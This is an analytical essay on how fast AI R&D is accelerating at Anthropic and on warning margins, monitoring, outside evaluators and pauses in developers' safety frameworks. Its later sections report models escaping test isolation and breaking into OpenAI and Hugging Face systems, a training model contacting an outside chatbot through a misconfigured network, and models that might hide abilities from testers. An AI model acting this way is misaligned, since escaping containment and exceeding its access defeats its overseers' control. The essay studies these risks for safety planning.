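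They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

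Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described the kinds of evidence that were missing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

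With a speed-up of 1.9, a six-month lag would now cover as much progress as 11.4 months did before. A speed-up of 1.4 would make it 8.4 months, and the full range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives 6.6 to 17.4 months. Applying the 1.9 to the 3.6-month doubling time as well would be a mistake, because METR estimated that doubling time from recent models and it may already include some of the same acceleration.

Part of the evidence comes from models the public couldn't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only public models, he writes, one could still argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Claude Mythos. If companies' internal models are pulling further ahead of their products, lags measured from public access increasingly understate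 the delay.

Outside reviewers can take months to reach even a tentative judgement about such models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That judgement came 16 weeks after 15 July, and METR needed access to private data to make it.

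AI could in principle speed up evaluators as much as developers. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for researchers' productivity. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling overall progress means finding algorithmic improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding them, and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each further improvement is harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

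The tenfold figure depends on a very simple model of research, and test makers have reported no comparable gain. Adamczewski guessed only a twofold gain for building benchmarks at Epoch AI, and METR's staff did not find model-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America connects results like this to training, since developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but not for a good choice of what to investigate next. Designing a test for a danger that nobody has measured before consists mostly of such choices.

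## What the lags mean for preparedness frameworks

A preparedness framework is useful only if it gives the developer enough warning to act. How much warning is enough depends on how often the developer tests its models, how long it takes to decide what to do and add safeguards, and how much the models improve in the meantime. Anthropic once published a numerical margin between its warning threshold and dangerous capabilities, but dropped it in 2024.

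### The current frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It lists four developments that call for stronger safeguards:

- A model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
- A model can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
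- People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify the tests that determine whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its test results, safeguards and judgement of the remaining risk. If, between reports, it decides that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

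The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether development and release can go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects part of the board, must also approve the report.

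The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a separate document for complying with Californian and EU law.

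Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The company regularly tests its strongest models against an alert threshold set below the dangerous level. If a model triggers the alert, the company draws up a response plan. Before release, a governance body must accept a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

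### Anthropic's first interval and buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was more precise. It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. The tests were meant to ensure that a model just below the warning threshold would need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

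In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much further a model might improve. It said that quarterly deadlines had made its teams focus on running tests instead of improving them, and that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the policy in its first year and found that staff had finished the latest round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and in one field staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

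The stated reasons for the two changes are believable, but the changes conflict, because a developer that tests half as often needs a wider buffer.

### How wide the margin must be

Suppose that a developer raises the alarm when a model's time horizon reaches A, and that the model becomes dangerous at a horizon of B. The margin between them, in doublings, is

m = log₂(B / A).

Let T be the longest time that can pass between the model reaching A and the developer having safeguards in place. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it doubles T/d times while the developer responds. The safeguards are ready in time only if

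m ≥ T / d.

In the worst case, a model passes the alert level just after a round of tests. If the next round starts three months later, takes one month to run, and is followed by half a month of deliberation and three months of work on safeguards, then T is 7.5 months. The margin must be at least 1.1 doublings if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 2.1 if it doubles every 3.6 months. For a danger level of 100 hours, the developer would have to set the alert level at about 48 hours in the first case and about 24 hours in the second.

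This assumes that the tests measure ability exactly. If they can understate it by *e* doublings, the condition becomes

m ≥ T / d + e.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the upper end of its 95% interval was 66 hours, which is 2.5 doublings higher. Adding that error to the 2.1 doublings gives a margin of about 4.5. The alarm for a 100-hour danger would then have to be set at about four hours, which leading models had already passed by February 2026. A developer using this margin would have had its alarm triggered for most of the year.

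The same calculation applies to Anthropic's old buffer, which was sixfold growth in effective compute. To explain what doubling the pace of progress means, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, sixfold growth would take 9.8 months, which is enough time for a response that takes 7.5 months. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and sixfold growth would take only 4.9 months, so the buffer would be too small. The ninefold figure is an illustration, and a single large training run can add effective compute much faster than the yearly average.

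### When the tests could not settle the matter

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it had reserved for models that could help people who have basic training make weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out this ability in every earlier model through testing. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the ability. The safeguards included filters that check conversations for help with such weapons, and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

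OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

In both cases an inconclusive test led to the same response as a positive one would have. This rule avoids waiting for proof, but the safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary. The wait would have been long, since the laboratory trial of AI help for novices appeared nine months after Opus 4's release and still left the question open.

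Automated research has been harder to handle this way. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic still published an analysis of how the model might commit sabotage.

Anthropic has since reworded this threshold several times. In version 3.4, a doubling of the pace of progress counts only if automated research is a plausible cause of much of it and the trend seems likely to speed up further. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even that detailed study couldn't show which side of a doubling the company was on. (METR's baseline also differs somewhat from the one in the policy.)

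The latest rewording of the threshold took effect on 8 July, a week before the date for which Anthropic assessed its models in its August report. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this hard to define, which is plausible. But outsiders can't check much against a threshold that the developer redefines as its models approach it.

OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty over hacking in August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The two weeks match the half-month for deliberation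 in the example above, but OpenAI had already tightened its monitoring and slowed training before it was sure.

### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face breach

An earlier incident involving a different model had already shown that checks before release can come too late. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Nobody was monitoring it because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

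Tests before internal use had also missed other problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways once employees began to use it. The company suspended access and built new tests based on the failures.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Constantin. It also required a new kind of monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its more capable models. The monitor checks the model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

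OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Both the model and its safeguards must undergo a safety review before each move to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Before employees can use a model outside the isolated environment, staff test whether it tries to get round security limits and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. They also replay records of past programming work to see what the model does. OpenAI believes internal use greatly increases risk, because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code.

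An incident on 20 September illustrates the new response times. A model in training used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A central control system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

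These times are far shorter than the months in the safety-margin example, but they are for monitoring, which detects misbehavior. Misbehavior may be the first sign of an ability that the tests had missed, but a monitor doesn't detect that a model has become able to do serious harm if the model is behaving well.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends a written safety argument before any of the largest reinforcement learning runs continues, but says these arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. It is less clear who will judge them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

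### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. On misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that its tests suggest severe misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, abilities might change suddenly as models grow, or models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

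Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

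If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, somebody has to check again whenever models improve. The review came out 14 weeks after the date it covered. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in that time. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the review didn't cover.

### Whether tests can rule out danger

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that current testing methods can't solve this problem. They point out that a test can set a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper one, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. Tests also can't reliably predict what the next model will do, or how an autonomous system will behave when it has a reason to deceive its testers. They still consider tests valuable,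 but conclude that nobody should rely on them as the main protection.

Without proof, a developer can still estimate how much ability its tests usually miss and add that to the margin, as *e* does in the formula above. This estimate can account for misses that later, better tests reveal, but it would be too low for a model that deliberately hides an ability from every test.

Developers can also treat an inconclusive result as if the test had found the dangerous capability, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. If tests can't set an upper limit on what a model can do, the developer then adds safeguards too early instead of too late. But it still needs some reason to add them, and it can't add safeguards against a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

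A third reply is to argue for safety on other grounds, such as by showing that a model could not get out of its environment even if it tried. OpenAI now attempts roughly this during research. That argument also depends on tests, because OpenAI checks the isolation by having its strongest models try to break it, and stronger models might succeed even if those fail.

Barnett and Thiergart's point seems right and applies directly to METR's review. METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but tests are worst at establishing such limits. This weakness does less damage to a framework with a wide margin than to one that waits for a clear result.

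### What each remedy would gain

Most proposed remedies either shorten the response or stop the model from improving while the response is under way. The table applies four of them to the 7.5-month example, without accounting for measurement error. The pause starts when the test results arrive and lasts until the safeguards are ready.

| Change to the example | Months of improvement before safeguards | Margin at a 7-month doubling time | Margin at a 3.6-month doubling time |
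|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1.1 doublings | 2.1 doublings |
| Tests every month | 5.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Safeguards ready in advance | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Pause after the tests | 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Monthly tests and safeguards ready in advance | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

### Harder and more frequent tests

Building tests before models can pass them, and making them hard enough to cover the danger level, reduces the measurement error. For Claude Opus 4.6, that error was 2.5 doublings, compared with 2.1 for the response itself, so these tests may be the most useful thing to spend money on. They are expensive because long tasks need skilled people for weeks, and tests of weapons knowledge can also be hazardous.

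The best objection comes from the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test. OpenAI had reduced safeguards so that staff could see the models' full capabilities. A harder hacking test can prompt a more capable attack, so it also needs stronger isolation, which takes time to build.

Testing can also become more frequent. Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that a program generates as they run, and private question sets under strict access controls. They want this work done outside the large AI companies, with steady public funding. They also suggest combining several rough indicators, such as time horizons and researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them, instead of relying on one precise measure.

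Anthropic's experience counts against very frequent testing, because even a three-month schedule left its staff too little time to improve the tests. Some trials, such as the laboratory trial with novices, take too long to run monthly, however much money a developer spends. Developers could run quick automated tests continuously and use the slower trials to interpret the scores.

### Safeguards by default

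In the example, building safeguards before they are needed saves a developer three months, as much as testing continuously would. The developer can then turn them on at the first inconclusive test result, or keep them on all the time.

Safeguards affect ordinary users and increase the developer's use of computing power. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of its weapons filters increased computing use by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of requests. The computing overhead of OpenAI's monitoring is about 20%. Filters can also hinder biologists and security researchers who have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects, so OpenAI vets some of them and gives them access to more capable versions.

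A stronger objection is that safeguards protect only against dangers that somebody has foreseen. A filter for questions about weapons would not have stopped a research model from breaking out of a test. Filters also don't help once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who runs the model can remove the filters. Even where filters apply, they may not work well, since most novices in one 2025 study got sensitive biological information without much difficulty.

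### Outside evaluators

METR wrote its October review under fairly weak terms. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have stopped publication or removed any passage, though it did neither. On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for future work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

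This should let outsiders learn of a problem sooner, since they no longer have to wait for a report. The company still has to give up some secrecy, and METR has to commit a large share of its staff.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

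In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the main problem is that evaluators have few standards to audit against. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop better standards.

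The two criticisms call for different changes. A law could give evaluators a right of access that no company can revoke, which would address Gyges's criticism but not Cotra's. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. In other cases, it requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, and that review may be private.

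### Pauses

OpenAI has shown that a company can stop without waiting for its rivals. In August 2026 it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned run on hold. After the model had reached the outside chatbot, OpenAI paused again, stopping all training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During this second pause it added two independent layers of network protection. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the restart.

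An 11-day pause lasts only a tenth of the doubling time at the faster pace. It helps if the company uses the time to finish a particular safeguard, as OpenAI did, but not if it still needs a test that will take a year to build.

Anthropic objects that careless rivals would continue during longer pauses and set the pace for everyone. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead, so it would lose little by stopping. In the other, every relevant competitor has strong safeguards, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to continue is greatest. Anthropic says only that it might pause then too.

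GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives this change a qualified defence, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Both points can be true, since a promise to pause that a company drops under competition was never much of a safeguard, but people who believed it lost the chance to press for a law instead.

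### Resilience

Society can also prepare for dangerous abilities that developers fail to detect or contain. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience raises the danger level B in the safety-margin formula instead of shortening the response. If hospitals and power companies repaired their software so thoroughly that an attacker needed a model with twice the time horizon to do the same damage, they would gain one doubling time, which is seven months at the older pace and 3.6 months at the newer one.

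Resilience has the advantage of working against models from any developer, including those with no framework. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar argument about hacking. It describes a "defender's window", a short period in which people who protect computer systems can use advanced AI before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. OpenAI wants governments to require better security and to help give defenders access to strong models.

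A brief window may not be long enough to fix the weaknesses OpenAI lists, which include insecure software, poor access controls and neglected maintenance, because they have persisted for decades. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will hold back AI's effects more than any limit on its abilities. It would also hold back defences, and a small group of attackers has far less to reorganise than a hospital does.
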